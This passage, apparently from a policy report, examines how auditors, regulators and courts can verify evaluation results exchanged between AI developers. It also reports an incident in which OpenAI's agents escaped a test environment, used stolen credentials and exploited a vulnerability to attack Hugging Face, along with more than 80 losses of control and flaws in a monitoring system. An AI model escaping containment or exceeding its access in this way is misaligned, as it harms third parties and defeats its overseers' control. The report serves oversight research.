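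Auditors may need persistence to get a complete record. METR and Redwood Research, two American nonprofits that study AI safety, investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July 2026. Reuters reported that they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. The researchers pointed out gaps in the transcripts and received a more complete set only on the last visit.

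The third test covers access and deletion. The agreement might name six people at B who may open A's test harness. The auditor compares the access log with that list and with staff records that show who has changed jobs. It also looks for copies outside the logged system, such as on laptops or in chat messages. If B's log records that someone deleted the harness after two years, the auditor can restore a later backup and search for it there.

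Checking how B used the data is harder. Before sending the files, A can hide a few unique, meaningless strings of characters in them. The auditor then searches B's training data and product code for those strings. The auditor should also interview B's engineers and compare B's record of each use with the permitted uses. These checks can catch copying, but not the use of ideas that the engineers remember.

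Finally, the auditor checks whether B answered A's warnings. For each warning, B should be able to show when it arrived, who read it, what tests B ran and who decided what to do. A reasoned decision to do nothing counts as an answer. The auditor can tell A that B dealt with the warning by the agreed deadline. The details might reveal B's launch plans to a competitor, so the auditor should give them only to B's board or a regulator.

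### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

The last test matters because there is little public evidence of how companies respond. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, examined 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The paper classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

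Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86 per cent), the researchers found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. A response counted only if the company described a particular measure, such as a model change or a new safeguard, and attributed it to the finding. Governments did little better. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

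The 86 per cent figure measures public documentation, so it probably overstates how often companies did nothing. A company may fix a weakness quietly, or fix it without crediting the evaluator. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company made a quiet fix or did nothing. An auditor with access to the company's internal records could tell, and could publish the proportion of warnings that received a proper response without describing any of the warnings.

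### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for auditing developers. It defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep and secure access to non-public information.

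Their audits would cover the whole company, because a model can do harm before anyone outside has used it. The auditor would examine deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, information security and wider social effects such as addiction. Besides the models, it would look at computing hardware and how managers make safety decisions.

Readers of an audit report also need to know how much confidence it deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). An AAL-1 audit relies heavily on what the company supplies and mainly concerns one system. They consider AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon.

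At AAL-3 the auditor takes even less for granted, and at AAL-4 it can rule out deception serious enough to change its conclusions. According to the paper, neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet. Today, therefore, a recipient cannot be sure, even after a good audit, that A has not deliberately hidden a bad result.

Brundage and colleagues also want each audit report to state the conditions under which it remains valid, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change, for example because the developer has updated the model. An exchange could adopt the same rule. If A changed its model after an audit, it would have to tell B that the auditor's conclusion no longer applied.

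Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out evaluations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and stand to gain from a larger market for audits. Their argument for more auditing should therefore be read with some care, but this interest does not explain their low estimate of what audits can currently achieve.

### Levels of access

An assurance level describes how much confidence an audit provides, which depends largely on what the auditor could see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three levels. AL1 is one of these access levels, while AAL-1 is an assurance level from a separate scheme.

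| Access level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer discloses | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Enter prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's reasoning ("black-box") | Minimal information, such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards | A minor update or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune the model and see some internal values, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word ("grey-box") | Substantial information, such as the methods and sample sizes of internal tests | A significant increase in ability |
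| AL3 | Examine and change the model's internal calculations ("white-box") | Comprehensive information, including full internal evaluation reports and red-team transcripts | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

The levels are meant to clarify the "appropriate" access that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for but does not define in detail. The code is voluntary and helps developers comply with the AI Act. Charnock and colleagues believe their levels match the code's references to best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods.

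Deeper access reduces the risk that an evaluator misses a dangerous ability, but the probabilities visible at AL2 can reveal the model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues recommend temporary accounts, logs of what evaluators open and, for the most sensitive material, reading rooms on the developer's premises.

The disclosure column matters most for auditing an exchange. At the minimal level, the developer might only state, yes or no, whether its internal results agree with the evaluator's. OpenAI once gave METR such a statement. It is useful, but it comes from the company whose honesty is in question. To discover that A sent B the best of four results, an auditor would need the full internal reports that Charnock and colleagues place at the comprehensive level. The auditor would also need A's record of what it sent, which their scheme does not cover because they designed it for testing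 models.

Time is another limit. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only about a week with each model. A week is enough to find obvious weaknesses but rarely enough to design new tests or repeat failed ones. If the evaluation takes longer, however, the developer may change the model before releasing it, and the results will then apply to a version that nobody will use.

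### What evaluators could see and publish in 2026

Developers negotiate access and publication separately with each evaluator, so the terms have varied a great deal within a single year.

In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI provided the final model and a "railfree" version through an API, along with the model's raw reasoning and answers to questions about risk. This was black-box access, though generous. METR disclosed that, because it had received sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post.

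The next arrangement gave outsiders much deeper access but less freedom to describe it. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher inside OpenAI to test its system for monitoring AI agents. This was a pilot of embedded evaluation, in which an outside organisation's staff work inside the developer with nearly the same access as employees. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that stayed in the building.

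In the pilot, the evaluators found flaws in the monitoring system. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, although they had been able to do so in some earlier evaluations. They said they expected more transparency in future. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they did not verify the fixes.

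These terms may have suited a three-week experiment, but they would not work well for an exchange. A developer that read the summary could not tell how much OpenAI had removed, and would have only OpenAI's assurance that the problems were gone. An auditor of warnings and responses would need to return to check that the problems had been fixed.

OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators in November improved on the pilot in one important respect. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes the terms that Apollo Research announced. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports, including a list of the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions. It may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how each redaction affects its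 conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

Under a separate clause, Apollo cannot publish information from its discussions with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its findings. The clause protects OpenAI against careless remarks and misunderstandings. But an employee's account may be the first sign that a test run is missing from the records, and OpenAI could use the clause to keep that account out of the report.

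The other agreements are narrower. Transluce has six weeks and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment covers less than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but noted that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce and OpenAI intend to begin a second assessment in early 2027, which may come closer to such a check because it would include information on how test results influence release decisions.

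Anthropic classifies its evaluators by how much freedom they have. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing the redacted material.

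That is the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can also publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started there by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work and build a relationship with the company.

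A new evaluator may well make more mistakes, but Anthropic could correct those by commenting on a draft. An approval right also lets Anthropic block a report with no mistakes. Developer B should give less weight to a favourable report from the lowest tier, because it cannot know whether Anthropic would have blocked an unfavourable one.

### The dispute over redaction

Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI feared embedded staff might take proprietary information to a rival. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that evaluators who work for several developers might do this unintentionally. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, by the British defence institute RUSI, adds that hostile states or criminals could exploit an evaluator's access to steal a model, tamper with it or turn it into a weapon.

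Evaluators are attractive targets for the same reason. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that METR keeps from most of its own staff. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers still stole one of its keys for using public models earlier in 2026, and others probed its systems. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. An auditor that held evaluation data from A, B and C would be a more valuable target than any one of them.

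Some redactions also protect the public, such as those that remove steps towards making a weapon. The companies therefore have a strong case for controlling particular facts, but a much weaker one for controlling conclusions, as both have publicly acknowledged. Amodei promised in September that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

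Critics worry less about individual deletions than about why evaluators might accept them. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they are expected to give something up in return for privileged access, even if nobody says so. More than 200 researchers signed a public letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed objected that the November agreements made it easy for the company to keep things hidden. They may resent their dismissal, but they had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face report and knew how such negotiations went.

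The best evidence for the critics comes from the evaluators. METR and Redwood told readers of the Hugging Face report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said they had drafted, edited and redacted the report partly with the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in mind. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four developers, that its need for good relationships with companies had affected the exercise's design. It offered participants a "silent exit option", set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and sometimes held back an unflattering claim.

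METR deserves credit for disclosing this pressure, and its account is credible because it had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Less candid evaluators probably face similar pressure.

Under the strongest practical compromise, used in Apollo's terms and METR's agreement with Anthropic, the company may remove a fact, but the evaluator can tell readers that something is missing and whether it matters. This still leaves some questions open. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it noted that the report relied substantially on internal evidence, such as staff surveys and private test suites, but it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of the public version. An auditor of an exchange should have to make that assessment, because B needs to know whether A withheld something for safety or convenience.

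### Who chooses the auditor and who pays

A developer usually decides who examines it. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models. Developers had themselves carried out 68 per cent of the 519 evaluations that the paper could map. The rest came from the same small group of outsiders across companies, and some of them received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate.

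Some evaluators avoid such payments. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* quotes METR's statement that it took no payment from OpenAI for that investigation. METR also reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which should make it less dependent on any one client. But even unpaid evaluators face pressure from developers, because they need access for future evaluations.

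Commercial ties can also be less direct than a fee. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of its four November evaluators, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, but readers should still know that OpenAI had wanted to buy it.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period before moving between auditing and industry. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want governments to create an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could set standards with government approval and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They urge more research into ways to pay auditors without relying on the company being audited.

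An exchange offers another way to keep a company from choosing its own auditor. A and B could both pay into a common fund and agree on a list of qualified auditors. B would choose the auditor that checks what A sent, and A would choose the one that checks how B used it. Each would have an incentive to choose a thorough auditor, but not one likely to leak the other's secrets, because the other could choose a leaky auditor in return.

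Reuters reported that the companies and evaluators are discussing whether to bar an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. The rule would reduce leaks but complicate audits, because an auditor tracing a result from A to B has to see records at both. The simplest solution is for separate teams to work at A and B and compare only hashes, file lists and dates, with a senior auditor resolving any mismatch.

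### The White House Accord and two state measures

Most embedded evaluations are voluntary. The White House Accord of September 2026 would make auditing more routine. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page with four layers: companies should have internal controls over their models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator that checks them again, and an independent board committee that oversees the reports.

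The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the Accord imposes no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. The Accord also sets no technical standard for the audits and does not name the auditors, so a company could satisfy it with either a careful investigation or a very shallow one.

The signatories met the administration's AI task force on 3 December 2026 and agreed on some dates. According to CNA, each will form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By then, the companies will also announce how they plan to introduce controls that monitor their models' alignment and stop the models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have a board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

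The deadlines are in an awkward order because each company should hire an auditor a month before it must have the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably check. An auditor hired early might help write those standards, but it would then be judging its own work. According to ITPro, OpenAI says that its November agreements support its commitments under the Accord. Those agreements concern alignment and monitoring, so they cover part of the Accord's external layer but not the biological and chemical risks it also mentions.

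Illinois's SB 315 includes a requirement that large developers undergo independent audits. California's AB 1405, which Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025, addresses the auditors. Under its original approach, AI auditors would enrol with a state agency, and people could report an enrolled auditor for misconduct. The two ideas complement each other, because requiring audits achieves little if anyone can claim to be an auditor.

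Unlike the Accord, a statute gives a state something to enforce. But neither the Accord nor a general duty to audit a developer's safety practices would necessarily lead anyone to examine an exchange. An auditor could approve A's controls without asking what A had told B. The easiest way to fill this gap would be to add the five tests to the auditor's instructions whenever a developer takes part in an exchange. A state law could require A to open its records to the auditor, and perhaps require the same of B if B did business in the state, but it could not give the auditor access to a building in Hangzhou.

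### Auditing across the Chinese border

The United States and China had a long dispute over this problem in financial auditing. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals, inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and interview the staff.

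For more than a decade the Chinese authorities prevented the PCAOB from fully inspecting auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing sovereignty and state secrets. Chinese companies could still sell shares to American investors, who had to rely on auditors that no American inspector had checked. In 2020 Luckin, a Chinese coffee chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that employees had invented around $300 million of sales.

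Congress responded that December with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The Act barred a company's shares from trading in the United States if the PCAOB had been unable to inspect its auditor for three consecutive years. Congress later reduced this to two years. Well over 100 Chinese companies risked losing their American listings.

In August 2022 the PCAOB signed an agreement with the Chinese authorities that let it choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting the authorities, see complete working papers and interview staff. For a few sensitive items, such as personal data, inspectors could read them but not take them away. The inspectors spent about nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by two firms, and in December the PCAOB announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time. The following May it reported serious deficiencies in seven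 of the eight audits.

A similar design could work for AI. C could hire a Chinese auditor to inspect its access logs and its use of A's data. Foreign inspectors would examine the auditor's working papers in Hong Kong without entering C's offices. They could read hazardous or personal material on site and take away only their notes. A body like the PCAOB for AI auditors would be close to the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

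But the 2022 agreement depended on the threat of delisting. Chinese companies had a great deal to lose, as did their government, which wanted them to raise money abroad. A could only threaten to stop sending C its evaluation results. Losing them might not matter much to C and would matter even less to Beijing. Governments could apply more pressure by making audits a condition of selling AI services in their markets, but that would affect C only if it had customers there.

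Each side would also have to accept inspection by the other. The PCAOB wanted to check Chinese accounts, but China did not need equivalent access to American ones. In an exchange of evaluation results, C has as much reason to doubt A's score as A has to doubt C's storage. Chinese inspectors would therefore ask to read the working papers of an American auditor that had worked inside a leading AI laboratory. The White House would be very unlikely to agree, since for a few weeks in 2026 it objected even to British testing of new American models.

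## What regulators and courts can do

Unlike auditors, regulators and courts can sometimes make developer A correct a result it hid or pay compensation, if A is within their jurisdiction. Most of their powers exist to protect the public, so they cover dealings between developers only incidentally.

### The European Commission's AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal powers over safety evaluations. It enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. These rules apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, and companies outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there. The AI Office can therefore act against A and C if they offer their models in the EU, as well as against B.

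*Article 53* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a developer to document its model's tests and their results, and to give this record to the AI Office on request. Developers of the most capable models must also test for large-scale dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that an open licence does not exempt these developers, so C could not avoid these duties by releasing its weights.

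The AI Office has three main powers, which Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes as escalating in sequence. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, it can first request the developer's documentation and anything else needed to judge whether the developer has complied. If the answer is not enough, the AI Office can use the European Commission's *Article 92* to test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to request access to the model and its source code. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can then ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

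A developer that refuses any of these requests risks a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a developer for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The word "incomplete" covers selective reporting. If the AI Office asked A for all its biology results and A sent only the lowest of four scores, the Commission could fine A even though that score was accurate.

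These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Before then, the Commission depended on goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about the Mythos model without getting access. The Commission is now building secure environments to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

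The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of requests about safety, security and independent external evaluations, and another about training data and copyright, which went to more than 30 companies. Arab48 reported that Chinese companies were among the recipients, but it is unclear which set they received. The Commission has not named the recipients, and a request does not mean a company has broken the law.

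The EU's voluntary Code of Practice adds detail to these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI have signed it. For each of its most capable models, a signatory gives the AI Office a report containing its evaluation results, its reasons for considering the risk acceptable and any reports from external evaluators. The signatory must use independent external evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable earlier one, or unless it has searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception could become a loophole if a company offers terms that good evaluators refuse.

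The AI Office does not pass these reports on to other developers. It can share confidential material with a foreign regulator only under the kind of confidentiality arrangement that Article 78 requires, and no such arrangement with an American or Chinese AI regulator appears to be public.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A would probably meet both thresholds. B might be too small, and California would have trouble enforcing the law against C unless C did business there.

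A large developer must publish its safety framework and, when it releases a new model, summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, but if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

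The developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety. It must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted versions for five years, so an investigator can obtain them.

Ziosi (2026) describes the approach in *Trust but Verify* as trusting companies to manage risk and disclose their evidence while government bodies check their claims. Ziosi acknowledges that California still needs better ways to evaluate models. The checking is currently the weaker part of this approach because SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services demand access to a model and test it.

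SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. This might cover a false score that A sent privately to B, because the prohibition is not limited to public statements, though no court appears to have decided the question. Only the state's Attorney General can seek the penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so B could report A but could not sue under this provision.

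Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reported an early accusation under SB 53. A watchdog group claimed in February that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI denied it.

California officials may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. The law does not list foreign governments, so a French regulator would normally see only what A had published.

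New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties on large developers whose models operate in New York. These developers must report safety incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, a rival developer cannot sue under the Act, and the Act creates no channel for sending results abroad.

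Neither state's position is entirely secure. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but Congress could override them.

### Britain and China

The UK AI Security Institute has no statutory powers, so it cannot fine a company or delay a release. It can test only what a developer agrees to provide, and it must respect the terms of that agreement when it shares results with foreign institutes. Even so, it tested Mythos while the Commission was still negotiating access, which suggests that technical expertise and good relations can sometimes achieve more than a law that has not yet taken effect.

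China's main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration. Its 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not research that stays inside a company. If a service could influence public opinion, the provider must do a security assessment and register its algorithm. A national standard calls for at least 2,000 test questions on 31 kinds of risk. Most of these risks concern content, such as political material and discrimination, so passing the tests is weak evidence that a model could not help make a weapon.

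The Cyberspace Administration can ask about training data and how an algorithm works. It can order corrections, suspend a service, and have foreign services blocked if they break the rules. It could therefore suspend C's chatbot in China, but do little to A beyond blocking its products there. The Chinese government can share C's results with another government, but C cannot hand its records to a foreign law enforcement agency without the official approval described earlier.

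### Whether a developer owes its rivals anything

All these laws require developers to report to an authority or the public, but none requires A to send its evaluation results to B or C. No other law in the EU, the United States or China appears to impose a general duty to share such results with other developers.

The closest exceptions are in supply chains. Under the AI Act, a developer must explain its model's capabilities and limitations to companies that build products on it. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), those companies can complain to the Commission if they suspect the developer has not met its obligations. B would have this right if it built a laboratory assistant on A's model, but not if it only competed with A.

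The EU's Cyber Resilience Act creates a similar duty from December 2027. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product must tell whoever makes or maintains the component. If B built A's software into a product and found a flaw in that software, B would have to warn A, but not C, even if the same attack might work on C's model.

Developers must use a contract to bind themselves to share results with a rival. Legislators could require developers to share results directly, but it would be easier to let a regulator forward a short warning, without trade secrets or hazardous details, when a danger reported by one developer probably affects others. Because the regulator would decide what to send, this would also reduce the competition problem.

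### How securities regulators get evidence from abroad

The AI Office would want records from Hangzhou if it suspected that C had misused A's data. Financial regulators face this problem regularly, because a trader in one country can manipulate shares in another. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) created a multilateral memorandum for such cases in 2002. More than 120 authorities have signed it, including the main securities regulators of the United States, France and China. Before signing, an authority must show that its own law lets it obtain and share the necessary evidence.

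Suppose the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) suspects a trader in Paris. It writes to its French counterpart with the facts, the law it believes the trader broke, the evidence it wants and how that evidence would help. The French regulator checks its own files and, if necessary, uses its legal powers to obtain bank and trading records, identify the owner of an account or take a statement. The SEC may use the evidence for its investigation and any resulting enforcement, but must keep it confidential and ask permission before using it for an unrelated purpose.

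The French regulator cannot refuse a request for help just because the trader's conduct would be legal in France. It can refuse if helping would break French law, if the request does not follow the memorandum's terms, or if helping would harm the public interest or essential national interests. It can also refuse if France has already begun criminal proceedings against the same people over the same facts, or has already punished them on the same charges. If it refuses, it must give its reasons.

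Regulators made 56 requests under the memorandum in 2003 and more than 3,000 a year by the mid-2010s. They evidently find it useful, but these counts don't measure how complete or quick the answers were. IOSCO later added an enhanced version that covers auditors' working papers, telephone records and asset freezes, but far fewer regulators have signed it.

The memorandum is not legally binding, and its effect in China has been limited. The Chinese securities regulator signed in 2007, but the dispute over inspecting Chinese auditors continued for another 15 years. Since 2020, Chinese law has also barred foreign securities regulators from gathering evidence directly in China and barred companies from sending securities records abroad without approval.

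AI regulators have no equivalent of IOSCO's information-sharing agreement between securities regulators, which is open only to regulators that can compel evidence. Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes mainly share methods, and those that cannot compel evidence, such as the UK AI Security Institute, could not meet IOSCO's requirement. The EU AI Office probably could, because it can demand documents and fine a company that refuses.

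The closest substitute in the United States is the SAFE WEB Act of 2006. It lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) share confidential files with foreign law enforcement agencies, and use its investigative powers on their behalf, in cases of deception and similar misconduct. A French consumer authority could ask the FTC for help if A had made false safety claims to French customers. The act is much less suited to finding out whether A designed a biology test properly. It expires in September 2027 unless Congress renews it.

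### False safety claims in court

The FTC and state attorneys general can sue a company that misleads the public about safety, even without a special AI law. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reported that the state's claims include deceptive practices, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state is asking for damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

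Florida later asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If a court granted the order, OpenAI would have to accept outside scrutiny that it can now negotiate or refuse.

Developer B could itself sue A for fraud if A lied to it privately. B would have to prove that A knowingly made a false statement to influence B, that B reasonably relied on it and that B lost money as a result. Suppose A knew that its model's success rate was 30 per cent but reported 45 per cent to frighten B into delaying a launch by three months. B could point to the sales it lost in that time. If A instead reported 23 per cent to seem safe, B would struggle to show a loss. In either case A would argue that B should not have trusted an unchecked number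 from a competitor.

A lawsuit can also force A to produce records that it would not put into an exchange. A US law, section 1782 of Title 28, lets an American court order a company in its district to provide evidence for a foreign court or public tribunal. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the chipmaker AMD wanted documents from its rival Intel to support a complaint to the European Commission. The Supreme Court held that American courts could order Intel to provide them but did not have to, and the lower court eventually refused.

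B could use the same law if it sued A in France or complained to the Commission, but not for a private arbitration in Singapore, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that section 1782 does not cover private commercial arbitration abroad. Arbitration awards are easier to enforce in China, but companies that choose arbitration may give up this way of getting evidence.

### California's suit against OpenAI

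California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack in July and other incidents. The case does not involve an exchange of evaluation results, but it is an unusually direct test of whether a court will hold a developer responsible for how it tests its models and what it says about those tests.

OpenAI itself announced in July that its AI had escaped from a test environment, used stolen credentials and exploited an unknown vulnerability to enter Hugging Face's servers, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

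California alleges much more, claiming that OpenAI misled the public about its safety controls and knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen a flawed and exploitable test environment.

According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state makes two legal claims. It claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance, meaning it endangered a considerable number of people. The complaint also says OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes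 that these are incidents the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

California wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalty would total only $400,000, and the court-ordered changes would probably matter more to OpenAI. But the court might count violations differently, for example by treating each misleading statement to each user as one, which could produce a far larger sum.

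The investigation also shows how hard evidence is to obtain, even from a company in the same state. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a formal demand for information around the beginning of October. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), citing CyberScoop, reported the state's allegation that OpenAI had obstructed its inquiries by answering with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. A regulator in Paris or Beijing would have even less power to obtain the same records.

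### Liability after a warning

If B ignored A's warning and a criminal used B's model to hurt people, the victims might sue B for negligence. They would generally have to show that B owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused their injuries. The warning would mainly help them show that B failed to take reasonable care, because it shows that B knew about the danger.

The American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for this in 1947. Under it, a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose delaying the model would cost B $10 million and an attack would cause $5 billion of harm. If B reasonably estimates the chance of an attack at 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is $500,000 and the delay looks excessive. If A's warning raises that estimate to 1 in 100, the expected harm is $50 million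 and releasing the model on schedule looks careless. Judges and juries rarely have numbers this precise, but they often reason in a similar way.

Causation is harder to prove. B would argue that the criminal was responsible and could have found the same instructions elsewhere. Any uplift A had measured in its own model might then become evidence, though B's model might have provided more or less.

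The EU's new Product Liability Directive requires an injured person to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person may be able to sue its EU importer or representative instead.

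The directive also helps victims get evidence. If a victim presents enough facts to make a claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, including its evaluation records. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or causation if the victim shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

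A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A's warning could badly weaken that defence, especially if it included a method that B could have used to test its own model. But only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for losses such as injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data, so B could not use it to recover the cost of relying on a false score.

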